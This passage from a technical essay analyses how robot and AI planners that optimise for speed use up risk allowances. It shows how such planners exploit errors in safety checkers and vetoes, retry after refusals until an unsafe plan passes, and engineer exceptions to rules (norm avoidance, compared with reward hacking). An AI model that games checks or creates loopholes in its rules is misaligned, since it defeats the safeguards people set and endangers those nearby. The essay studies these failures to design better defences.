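The bound is a maximum, and a robot that chose at random among the permitted actions might lose far less safety value. But the time objective makes the robot take the extra permitted risk wherever that saves time. In the earlier junction example, taking the side aisle lowers the safety value by 0.1 and saves 30 seconds, which a tolerance of 0.2 allows. On a route with ten such junctions, the robot loses 1.0 of safety value in total, five times the tolerance, without breaking its rule.

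To keep the total loss below 0.01 at the same discount factor, the designer would need a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, which is probably smaller than the error in most learned values. A tolerance on the whole trip avoids the accumulation, but then the robot has to track how much of that tolerance it has used.

Skalse and colleagues also allow a tolerance that is a fraction of the best value, which helps when nobody knows the scale of the reward. When applied to safety, however, it lets the robot take the most extra risk for efficiency in the most dangerous situations. A tolerance of 10% permits an extra risk of 0.1 where the safest action has a risk of 1, and an extra risk of 5 where the safest action has a risk of 50.

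### Fifty on one trip, zero on the rest

A limit on average risk lets a robot take more risk on some trips if it takes less on others. A robot that runs a risk of 50 on one trip in five and 0 on the others has an average risk of 10, which meets a limit of 10. Planning for efficiency can produce this pattern if a short cut saves the most time at the change of shift, when the aisles are full. People walking through the aisles at that hour would then face five times the average risk allowed.

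*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that most constrained training methods limit only the average cost.

Other risk measures account for bad trips separately. Value at risk is a percentile, the level that a given share of trips does not exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst trips, such as the worst 10%. For the robot with risks of 50 and 0, they give very different results.

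| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average over all trips | 10 |
| 75th percentile | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 50 |
| CVaR, worst 40% of trips | 25 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of trips | 50 |

A limit of 10 on either CVaR would rule this robot out, but a limit on the 75th percentile would make it look perfectly safe.

CVaR is still an average, though, so low risk on some of the worst trips can offset high risk on others. A robot with a risk of 100 on one trip in a hundred and 0 on all the others has a CVaR of 10 over the worst 10%. A limit on the worst single trip would prevent that, but one extreme case could then rule out an otherwise good plan.

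### A merge onto the highway

Wongpiromsarn builds these measures into rulebooks. In a risk-aware rulebook, each rule has its own risk measure and its own threshold. If qᵢ is a plan's risk of breaking rule i and γᵢ is the threshold, the planner compares plans by their excess risk,

eᵢ = max(qᵢ − γᵢ, 0),

starting with the most important rule. As in other thresholded orders, reducing a risk below its threshold earns no further credit. Wongpiromsarn chose this deliberately, so that lower-priority rules can influence the decision.

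The main experiment simulates a car travelling at 15 metres per second. It has five seconds to merge between two cars in the next lane, one starting about 45 metres ahead and the other about 35 metres behind. The software tests each candidate path in the same 200 scenarios, in which the other drivers respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all.

| Priority | Violation | Risk measure | Threshold |
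|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overlap with another car | CVaR, worst 5% | 0.015 m |
| 2 | Braking by the car behind | CVaR, worst 10% | 2.75 m/s² |
| 3 | Shortfall from a three-second gap | CVaR, worst 10% | 2.0 s |
| 4 | Uncomfortable acceleration or turning | None, since it doesn't depend on the other drivers | 0 |

The thresholds are looser than the rules' names suggest. The "three-second" rule allows an average gap of about one second in the worst tenth of scenarios. The collision rule allows an average overlap of 0.015 metres in the worst 5% of 200 scenarios, or 0.15 metres in total across those ten. A path that hits another car in only one scenario, with an overlap of 0.15 metres, therefore fully satisfies the rule and ranks as high on it as a path that never hits anything.

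The search began with a smooth path that ignored the other cars. That path already met the collision threshold, so the algorithm moved on after about a hundredth of a millisecond without looking for a safer one. The path exceeded the second rule's limit by 0.28 m/s², and within a millisecond the algorithm found one that was 0.07 m/s² below the limit. Some later candidates would have made the driver behind brake less, but they did not rank higher for it. A path that met the third threshold was already available, so the algorithm chose among the remaining paths by comfort.

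The final excess risks were 0, 0, 0 and 0.40. Excess risk is zero whether a path uses a tenth of its allowance or all of it, so these figures don't show how close the car came to its limits. For the same reason, the algorithm gained nothing by staying further below them. Comfort was the lowest-priority objective in this experiment, but optimizing travel time in its place could also use up the allowed risk.

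The search found its final path within 22 milliseconds, excluding simulation time. Its guarantees assume that the risk estimated from the 200 scenarios is exact, and Wongpiromsarn leaves the statistical error to future work.

### Making room for extreme costs

A limit on the worst trips depends on estimating how bad they are, which is hard because extreme costs are rare in training data. WCSAC, an earlier training method, limits CVaR but assumes that total costs follow a bell curve, while real costs may have a longer tail.

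EVO, the method of Gao and colleagues, uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large values. It collects the runs whose cost is above average and fits the amounts by which they exceed it with a generalised Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a longer tail. The amount that a proportion p of these excesses stays below is

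q = (σ/ξ) · ((1 − p)^(−ξ) − 1).

EVO then requires the average cost plus q to stay within the limit d, which tightens the limit on the average cost to d − q.

For example, suppose the limit is 25, the scale is 4 and p = 0.9. If ξ is 0.2, q is 11.7 and the average cost can be at most 13.3. If ξ is close to zero, q is 9.2 and the average cost can be as high as 15.8. So a robot whose bad runs are much worse than its ordinary ones must keep its average cost lower.

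Gao and colleagues tested EVO in simulated navigation and locomotion tasks with a cost limit of 25. Once EVO first met the limit, its average cost stayed below 25 for the rest of training. Its reward was about as high as that of Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits only the expected cost. On one navigation task, Constrained Policy Optimization got a higher reward but exceeded the limit. WCSAC exceeded the limit on two of the other tasks.

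The researchers describe this as zero constraint violations, but their curves show average costs, and their zero-violation theorem concerns the expected cost. For single runs, they prove only an upper bound on the probability of exceeding the limit. They also warn that the tail estimate may be poor when extreme costs are only slightly larger than normal ones.

A simpler version that used a fixed percentile also met the limit but earned less reward. EVO's advantage therefore comes from tightening the limit only as far as the tail requires. The policy still maximises reward within the tightened limit, so it can use all the risk that limit allows.

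### Using spare time for safety

Tightening a limit by hand has a similar effect. With a limit of 9 instead of 10, the warehouse planner chooses C, which is exactly at the new limit. A tighter limit lowers the risk, but the planner still goes as close to the limit as the available plans allow.

Designers could also reward extra margin by ranking any further reduction in risk above time. Taken literally, this rule restores the strict order, so the planner chooses D however long the delay.

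Putting a tolerance on time instead of on risk is more useful. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) takes this approach to a policy's robustness to disturbances. It requires performance to be within a set amount of the best achievable, then looks for the most robust policy that qualifies.

In the warehouse, the planner would keep the lawful plans with a risk of at most 10, narrow these to the ones within a set number of seconds of the fastest, and choose the safest of those left.

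| Time tolerance | Plans kept | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | B | B |
| 20 s | B, C | C |
| 105 s | B, C, D | D |

The planner must still meet the fixed limit first. It then uses any spare time to reduce risk further, whereas with an ordinary threshold it would take more risk, up to the threshold, to save time. The manager also sets a number of seconds, which is easier to judge than a number of collisions per million trips.

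However, the planner will use up to the full tolerance for a tiny improvement. With 20 seconds available, it uses 15 of them by choosing C, which reduces the risk only from 10 to 9. A strict order usually has this fault too, but here the designer has limited how much time can be lost.

### How close a robot may come to a person

For robot arms that work beside people, the allowed risk is expressed as a distance between the arm and a person. In speed and separation monitoring, the arm slows or stops as a person approaches, so that it comes to rest before they can reach it. The 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set out how to calculate the required distance.

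ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current standard for industrial robot applications, now includes most of that specification. Its mandatory Annex L covers the separation distance, and the original formulas moved there, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). The standard does not cover the movement of a robot on a mobile platform, so the following example uses an arm fixed in place.

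The required distance is

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + C + Z.

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. Tᵣ is the time the system takes to react, Tₛ is the time the robot takes to stop, and B is the distance the robot travels while braking. C allows for how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

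*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a related standard, ISO 13855, fixes a person's walking speed at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the robot moves at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to stop and covers 0.15 metres while braking, and that C and Z add up to 0.3 metres. The table compares a reaction time of 0.1 seconds with an assumed 0.05.

| Part of the distance | Reaction 0.1 s | Reaction 0.05 s |
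|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.64 m | 0.56 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 1.06 m |

If the true reaction time is 0.1 seconds, the person and the robot together cover 0.89 metres before the robot stops. If they start 1.19 metres apart, they end up 0.30 metres apart, and the allowances are intact. If they start 1.06 metres apart, they end up 0.17 metres apart, and nearly half of the total allowance is used up before any sensor error or outstretched hand is taken into account.

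If a controller always runs the robot as fast as the formula permits, the robot moves faster under the optimistic figure of 0.05 seconds. With the same brakes and a person 1.19 metres away, its speed is about 1.15 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s.

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of safety method affects productivity. The conventional method assumes that a person keeps walking towards the arm at a constant speed. Their method uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and the arm would get while the arm brakes. In 15,000 seconds of simulated pick-and-place work, their preferred controller completed 789 laps, compared with 41 for the conventional one.

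Much of that gain presumably comes from better information, since people near a robot rarely walk straight at it. But in a test on a real arm, the arm was sometimes still moving towards the person while the predicted distance was below the required minimum. This happened when the predicted distance fell faster than the arm could reverse.

Parma and colleagues suggest enlarging C to deal with this. They also hope better forecasts of human movement will let them reduce C and so raise throughput. Their tuning software searched for settings that combined high speed with small tracking errors and few safety violations, so it balanced violations against speed and accuracy. The controller then strictly enforced its distance condition using those settings.

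### Whether an allowance is there to be used

A defender of thresholds could reply that if the risk allowance is set properly, the robot may use it. If the site has decided that a risk of 10 is acceptable, then B is acceptable, and sending the robot by D adds 105 seconds to every trip for safety the site doesn't require.

The reply is right if whoever set the limit expected every trip to carry that much risk. Suppose managers chose a limit of 10 after watching an older planner that picked among B, C and D at random, with an average risk of 6.7. Over two million trips, that planner would have had about 13 collisions, while one that always takes B would have 20. The managers may have expected the risk to reach 10 only rarely, but with the new planner it does so on every trip.

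The limit also has to cover the right unit. If the risk of each trip matters at the site, the limit must apply to each trip. The tolerances for individual steps must add up to no more than the total risk that people accept.

Finally, the numbers must be worst-case values. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional safety standards require reaction times to include worst-case software execution times and account for hardware faults. The paper's framework leaves out the distance the robot needs to stop, because its main aim is to avoid stopping. In the example above, this omission would shorten the required distance by 15 centimetres.

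For some machines, the worst case is hard to establish. A humanoid robot's stopping time depends on its balance and where it is in its stride, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* uses the longest measured time and does not call the resulting distance certified.

The person's speed is an assumption too. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. At the walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the required distance would be about 18 centimetres longer.

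When these conditions hold, a robot can use all the risk it is allowed and still be safe enough. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that recalculates the protective distance every 0.1 seconds, so the stop zone shrinks when the robot slows down. Production took 11% longer than with no safety stops, but less time than with a conventional method that adjusts speed by distance. At the speeds in the example above, a person and a robot can come 26 centimetres closer between calculations, so the reaction time has to include that interval.

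Conditions can also change after the engineers have set the allowance. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, the brakes weaken and sensor uncertainty increases by 10 centimetres. The required distance rises by 0.956 metres, to about 2.86 metres, and the weaker brakes account for 0.70 metres of the increase.

A robot 2.0 metres from a person had about 10 centimetres to spare before these changes and is 86 centimetres too close after them. A robot that normally kept 3 metres away would still be far enough away. A robot that speeds up whenever it has distance to spare has no such reserve, so its controller has to detect the weaker brakes and slow down before anyone walks towards it.

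## When the search for speed finds errors in the safety score

Even if speed can never override a safety veto, a dangerous plan can still pass when the checker underestimates its danger. A few such errors might not matter much if the planner chose at random among the accepted plans, but a planner that looks for the fastest one favours the plans that should have been rejected, because a dangerous short cut is often faster than any safe plan.

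### The fastest accepted plan

Suppose a planner generates 100 candidate plans. Twenty are unsafe, and all 20 are faster than every safe plan. The checker accepts all the safe plans and wrongly accepts each unsafe one with probability 5%, independently of the others. The planner then picks an unsafe plan unless the checker catches all 20, so the probability of an unsafe choice is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

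On average, 80 safe plans and one unsafe plan pass the checker. A planner that chose among them at random would pick an unsafe one about 1.2% of the time. Choosing for speed instead makes an unsafe choice about fifty times as likely. To reduce that probability to 1% while still choosing for speed, the checker's miss rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.05%.

The result depends on two assumptions: that the checker's errors are independent and that the unsafe plans are the fastest.

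| Change to the example | Probability of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Only 5 of the unsafe plans are faster than every safe plan | 23% |
| The unsafe plans form four groups of near-copies, and the checker treats each group alike | 19% |
| All 20 are near-copies, and the checker treats them alike | 5% |
| Speed is unrelated to danger | 1.2% |

A 5% error rate is less reassuring when the same error can repeat. If the checker wrongly rates a shortcut on a daily delivery route as safe, the robot may take it every day.

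### The optimiser's curse

The same effect occurs when the errors are small and as likely to be too high as too low. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decisions in which someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average.

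When a planner picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk, the optimizer's curse means that estimate tends to be too low. If three plans each have a true risk of 10 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the lowest estimate averages 8.3. With 100 such plans, it averages about 5. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction that the gap between the chosen option's estimated and true values shrinks as the options' true values lie further apart.

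A planner that picks the lowest risk estimate from equally risky plans underestimates the risk, but it hasn't chosen a worse plan. Choosing the fastest plan under a risk limit is more harmful. Suppose 100 plans have true risks of 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 20, and riskier plans are always faster. The planner accepts plans with an estimated risk of at most 10, and the estimates have the same errors as before. The fastest accepted plan has a true risk above 10 about 99% of the time, and above 12 more than half the time. An accepted plan picked at random is over the limit about 8% of the time.

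Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The planner here only has to keep the risk score under a limit, not minimize it, but searching for speed is still enough to find the plans whose scores are wrong.

### Learned critics that expect too little harm

Many robots use a critic, a neural network that predicts how much danger an action will lead to. The optimiser's curse can affect the critic during training, because its estimate for one step is often based on the lowest estimate among the next actions. If those actions all have a true danger score of 10 and the lowest estimate is 8.3, 8.3 becomes the training target for the step before, and the error can accumulate from step to step.

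Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the critic's cost predictions with the actual costs of running policies for 100 episodes. A standard method that learns from stored experience badly underestimated its costs and often exceeded its cost limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, ran 1,000 episodes per comparison and found that two other methods consistently underestimated costs.

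Gao, Ding and colleagues argue that the errors do most damage where reward is high. A high-reward action that breaks the limit looks safe if its estimated cost is too low, so the policy selects it. They measured the bias over the course of training but not how it varies with reward, so this link is an explanation of the violations, not a separate finding.

Errors in cost are also harder to tolerate than errors in reward. A reward critic that is 50 points too high on every action still ranks the actions correctly. But a cost critic has to predict correctly whether an action's cost is above or below a fixed limit, as *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) also points out.

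Adding a constant to every cost estimate didn't solve the problem. When Gao, Ding and colleagues tried constants of 3, 5 and 15, reward fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states the policy recently visited and raises the estimated cost of similar ones. This brought the bias close to zero and greatly reduced violations, but MICE can store only dangers that the robot has encountered or that appear in recorded data.

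A critic may also have to score actions that rarely appear in its training data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic trained only on the actions of a cautious policy, which may never grasp the bag in front of the robot. Once the robot is deployed, the critic has to score actions such as dragging that bag along a table.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, describe underestimated safety cost as a main reason why methods that learn from stored experience exceed their safety limits. Their method uses several critics that each predict a range of possible costs, then discards the lowest predictions and uses the rest.

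### Training behind a filter

A robot's policy can also learn with its safety filter switched on, so that its training includes the corrections the filter will make later. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that this eliminated violations during training and improved performance once the filter was in use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained this way for reward alone can eventually perform as well as one whose training accounts for the safety constraint.

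The result requires a perfect filter. If the filter lets some dangerous actions through, training for reward alone can push the policy toward them, because they still earn their full reward.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy in this way behind a learned filter. The policy proposes an action, and the filter changes it as little as possible while keeping the critic's predicted harm below a limit. On a simulated humanoid walking near areas reserved for people, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 80.4% to 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward. After a hard push, 85% of runs were safe with the filter and 22% without it. In some of the filtered runs, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area.

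The researchers also tested changes to parts of the system on two simpler tasks. In the first, a point earns the most reward outside the area where it must stay, so reward and safety conflict directly. In the second, a car drives in circles without crossing a boundary.

| Version | Point: safe runs | Car: safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 100% |
| New policy trained behind the finished filter | 99.98% | 100% |
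| Policy not trained through the filter | 97.5% | 98.4% |
| Critic trained without runs by a harm-avoiding backup policy | 83.9% | 97.7% |
| Search over 1,025 sampled actions in place of the filter network | 100% | 96.9% |
| Filter's maximum penalty for danger cut to a quarter | 0.01% | 95.3% |

The second row is the most direct test of whether a policy learns to exploit a fixed filter, and the policy hardly did so on these tasks. That is encouraging, but both tasks are far simpler than warehouse work, and the critic had seen a wide range of situations. Without the backup policy's runs, safety on the point task fell and varied greatly between training runs.

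The search in the fifth row samples actions, keeps those the critic accepts, and picks the one closest to the action the policy proposed. Choosing from a thousand candidates could turn up unsafe actions that the critic mistakenly accepts, which would explain the lower safety on the car task, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

A policy trained behind a filter also depends on that filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy learns to avoid actions that the filter would override, and the researchers call it critical to use the same filter on the deployed robot. An engineer who later fixes a flaw in the filter therefore needs to test the policy and filter together again.

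### Asking again after a refusal

When the safety checker rejects a plan, the planner usually tries another. If it proposes five unsafe plans and the checker has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%.

*LEASH*, published in November 2026, gives a planner this second chance on purpose. A fast "decision model" looks at the camera images and returns a safety score between 0 and 1 at three gates:

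- The task gate examines the instruction before planning starts, and can end the task.
- The action gate examines each proposed action.
- The commit gate examines two operations that may be irreversible, opening the gripper and pouring, just before they happen.

A proposal needs a score above 0.5 to pass each of the first two gates and above 0.3 to pass the third. After a refusal at the second or third gate, the planner either looks at the scene again and proposes a different action, or stops. The planner receives the decision but not the score, so it can't gradually adjust a bad plan to raise the score. Its instructions also forbid resubmitting an unchanged proposal.

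The researchers tested four planners on 92 simulated household tasks, three times each. They counted an outcome as harmful if damage occurred or would probably have occurred without intervention.

| Planner | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
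| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

On a physical arm, four of the five planners each caused no harm in 13 tasks with LEASH. Zero harmful tasks in 13 is consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 20%. Those four also failed to complete either task that involved moving a knife near a person's hand. Grok 4.7 still caused harm in five of its 13 tasks, down from ten.

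The gates account for only part of LEASH's safety results. LEASH also gives the planner a written safety policy, which the planners in the comparison did not have, and the researchers did not test the gates and the policy separately. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe goals, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest.

With GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the other gates appear to approve almost no unsafe proposals. Of the 846 to 2,288 approved proposals with a known outcome at each gate, at most two were unsafe. With GPT-6 Luna as the planner, however, 25 to 33 unsafe actions passed the action gate, depending on the decision model.

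These figures measure the share of approved actions that were unsafe, which depends heavily on what the planner proposes. Suppose a gate misses 5% of unsafe actions and accepts all safe ones. If one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, about one approval in 20,000 will be unsafe, but if one proposal in five is unsafe, one approval in 81 will be. The miss rate of LEASH's gates is unknown because the robot never carried out the refused actions, so nobody learned which were dangerous. The researchers could measure it by running those actions in simulation.

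Repeated refusals are a warning that the next proposal to pass may be unsafe. Suppose that four out of five proposals are safe on 90% of jobs, and none are safe on the other 10%. The checker again misses 5% of unsafe proposals. If the first proposal passes, it has about a 2% chance of being unsafe. If the first four fail and the fifth passes, the fifth has about an 81% chance of being unsafe, because four refusals in a row are rare on jobs where most proposals are safe.

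*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in language models' answers to mathematics problems. The more attempts a model needed before an answer passed an automatic checker, the more often the accepted answer was wrong. A robot should therefore call a person after the safety check rejects a few of its plans, or face a stricter safety limit with each new attempt.

### Rules that the robot can switch off

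A veto can also fail when all its estimates are correct. Suppose robots may use the warehouse's emergency corridor only if the main aisle is blocked. A robot could block the aisle with a pallet and then take the corridor. A checker that examined each action separately might find no rule broken.

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) describes norm avoidance, in which a robot brings about an exception to a norm and then takes advantage of it. The norm is "defeated", meaning that the exception suspends it. In one example, an automated tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It earns more by picking up more passengers, so it waits at a stop until it is late and then speeds. Alcaraz compares this with reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a flawed measure but does badly at what its designers wanted. Unlike such a system, the tram does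 complete its task, though in a way the rule was meant to prevent.

To decide whether the robot is to blame, Alcaraz has it learn a value Q_D(s, a, n) for each state s, action a and norm n. The value is 0 if the norm is expected to stay in force after the action and −1 if it is expected to be defeated. The robot is responsible for a defeat if some other available action x had a better value:

Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n).

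Leaving on time has a value of 0 for the tram and waiting has a value of −1, so a tram that waits is responsible for being late. If a signal failure has already delayed the tram, every action has a value of −1, so the tram is not responsible. The software records when a tram is responsible for being late, and if that tram later speeds, the exception no longer excuses it.

The robot uses these judgements to rank its objectives in lexicographic order. It first minimises violations of norms that are in force, then breaches of norms that it has itself defeated, and only then maximises reward.

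This order still has gaps. If an obstacle blocks the road, a car may drive on the pavement even when a lawful detour exists, because the car didn't cause the blockage. A second version therefore ranks reaching the goal, and then complying even with defeated norms, above reward. A third version excuses a robot that defeated a norm while pursuing another legitimate goal. For example, a home energy system may become entitled to buy more power because it shared some with its neighbours.

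Alcaraz compared the three versions on six small cases with no randomness. A policy that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one case, while the versions behaved correctly in four, five and six cases respectively. Alcaraz designed the cases and decided what counted as correct, so the results show that the definitions work as intended but don't measure how often a robot in a building would avoid a rule.

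The test for responsibility may be too sensitive when values are learned, because even a tiny difference between two estimates makes the robot responsible, including when that difference is noise. For unpredictable environments, Alcaraz suggests an order with a tolerance, which would again give the robot an allowance to use up.

The test also doesn't check whether defeating a rule made anyone less safe. Suppose a speed limit has an exception for empty aisles, and a robot asks people to leave an aisle before it speeds up. This counts against the robot in the basic test, although nobody is in danger. A designer could avoid this by writing the limit to apply only near people.

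### How well the remedies work

In the example with 100 candidates, several changes make an unsafe choice less likely.

| Method | Probability of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| Take the fastest accepted plan | 64% |
| Add a second checker that repeats half of the first one's misses | 40% |
| Choose at random from the fastest tenth of accepted plans | 12% |
| Generate 10 candidates, 2 of them unsafe | 10% |
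| Add a second checker with the same miss rate and independent errors | 5% |
| Choose at random from the fastest half of accepted plans | 2.5% |
| Choose at random from all accepted plans | 1.2% |

A second checker helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Asking the same checker again helps much less. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that repeated checks of one candidate are not independent, and that a majority vote can backfire. For instance, if a checker accepts a particular dangerous plan 60% of the time, the majority of three checks will accept it 65% of the time.

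Generating fewer candidates gives the planner fewer chances to choose a plan whose safety score is wrong. Auctions have a similar problem, since the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites experiments in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money while groups of three or four made some profit. However, a short list of candidates may leave out a plan that is both fast and safe.

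Choosing randomly among the accepted plans gives up speed, and it only helps if the alternative favours dangerous plans. In the score-then-shield experiments, random choice led to more collisions than a ranking that took account of collision risk. A planner with a reasonable risk estimate should use that estimate to choose instead, for example by taking the safest plan that is no more than a set time slower than the fastest.

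Conservative bounds add a margin for uncertainty to each risk estimate. In the example with true risks up to 20, the planner could accept only plans with estimates of 6 or less, which is two standard deviations below the limit of 10. The chance that the fastest accepted plan is truly over the limit would fall from 99% to about 7%. But with 1,000 plans spread over the same range, that chance would be about 57%, so the margin has to grow with the number of plans.

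Wu, Tang and colleagues set their margin by training several critics and adding a multiple of their disagreement to the average estimate. This made the policy safer but ruled out some good policies, so they added a second technique that reduces the disagreement as training continues. But all their critics learned from the same data, and if a danger is missing from that data, they may all misjudge it with equal confidence.

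Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the average for similar options. Suppose that plans as fast as this one have an average risk of 20, with a standard deviation of 4, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 2. An estimate of 8 then becomes 10.4, which exceeds a risk limit of 10. The correction has to compare the plan with others of similar speed, because fast plans tend to be dangerous and an average over all plans would hide this. *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues that the right correction also depends on whether the decision-maker wants to pick the best option or to estimate its value accurately.

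A risk score is calibrated if plans with a stated 5% risk cause harm 5% of the time. A score can be calibrated across all candidate plans but not across the ones the robot carries out. In the first example, an engineer who tested randomly chosen accepted plans would find about 1% unsafe, but 64% of the plans the planner chose were unsafe. The engineer needs to test the plans the planner chooses, and to repeat the test whenever the planner gets better at finding fast ones.

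## Who sets the limits and what moves them

Testing the plans that a planner chooses shows how often a robot exceeds its risk limit. Somebody still has to choose that limit, and that person is often also responsible for late deliveries. The warehouse managers, for instance, sped up deliveries by raising their risk limit, without changing the planner's priorities. Laws and standards take some of these decisions away from managers, but only where the rules are precise enough to check compliance.

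### Rules a program can test

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, limits a robot in reduced-speed mode to 250 millimetres per second, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Where people work beside a robot without a fence, the standard also limits the force and pressure of any contact, and it distinguishes between trapping a hand and pushing an arm aside.

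A veto can enforce the speed limit by comparing the robot's speed with the limit. The force limit is harder to enforce because force depends on the robot's mass and on which part of a person's body the robot hits, so engineers have to work out beforehand which movements stay within the limit. Part 2 of the standard also covers minimum separation distances, according to ISO, and those depend on reaction and braking times that someone has to measure.

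The standard leaves designers some choice about how reliable the veto has to be. It grades safety functions by "performance level", which describes how rarely a function may fail dangerously. The 2011 edition required level d for almost all of them. The new edition sets a default for each function, such as c for the emergency stop and d for reduced speed, and lets a designer depart from it after a more thorough risk assessment. A designer who needs to save money could use this option to justify a weaker veto, although the extra documentation would record the decision.

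Part 1 also assumes that the public is kept out of the workplace and that operators are working adults, as ISO states in its introduction. So the limits for a robot that delivers parcels along a pavement have to come from another source.

The EU listed the standard's 2025 edition as a harmonised standard under the 2006 Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the safety requirements it covers. The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions notes that a correction moved this date from 14 January.

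The EU has already amended the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act. The European Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, the general safety requirements apply in full, and manufacturers may rely on standards adopted under the AI Act. But the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet, so a company whose vision system detects people may have to set more of the thresholds itself.

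Traffic law also mixes rules that a program can test with duties that need judgement.

| Requirement | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Move at no more than 250 mm/s in reduced-speed mode | Speed | When the mode has to be on |
| Come to a complete stop at an all-way stop | Speed at the junction | Very little |
| Stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights | Whether the lights are on and the car is still | Very little, if the cameras recognise the bus |
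| Drive according to road conditions | Nothing until somebody supplies a number | The right speed |
| Break a road rule only with good reason | Whether the car broke the rule | Whether the reason was good enough |

A designer can turn "according to road conditions" into "at most 30 km/h in heavy rain", and a veto can enforce that limit perfectly. But the designer chose the number 30, and could have chosen it to keep journeys short. The same is true of any limit a designer sets to define "reasonable care".

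Someone also has to decide which rules apply, because a veto cannot enforce a rule that the manufacturer has left out. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial use of its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, after certifying that it met all applicable federal safety standards. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) lists several questions, including how far the certification depended on Tesla's own decisions that certain standards did not apply. NHTSA had made no finding when it opened the audit.

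### Mobileye's case for a reasonable risk

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues that the law can't demand the safest possible driving. It separates perception from driving policy. Whether there is a car ahead is a matter of fact, and fewer perception errors always make a better vehicle. Driving policy depends on what other people will do next, and a safer policy can be worse overall. On a residential street lined with parked cars, a child could run out at any moment, so the safest vehicle would crawl along and block traffic. Mobileye points out that no human drives like that, because society accepts some risk in return for usable roads.

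How slowly the vehicle must go depends on what its designers assume, for example that it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s².

| Nearest point at which a child might appear | Highest speed at which the vehicle can stop in time |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 6 km/h |
| 3 m | 14 km/h |
| 10 m | 32 km/h |

Whoever chooses the distance decides how much safety to give up for speed. The planner can treat the resulting speed limit as absolute.

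Mobileye wants regulators to make that choice. Speed limits already settle part of it by defining which speeds are too risky, but "drive according to road conditions" leaves the rest open. Mobileye's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, calculates safe distances from worst-case assumptions about other road users, and regulators in each territory could set the numbers in those assumptions. They would also set an acceptable average distance between failures, starting from the figure for human drivers, which Mobileye puts at about 500,000 miles.

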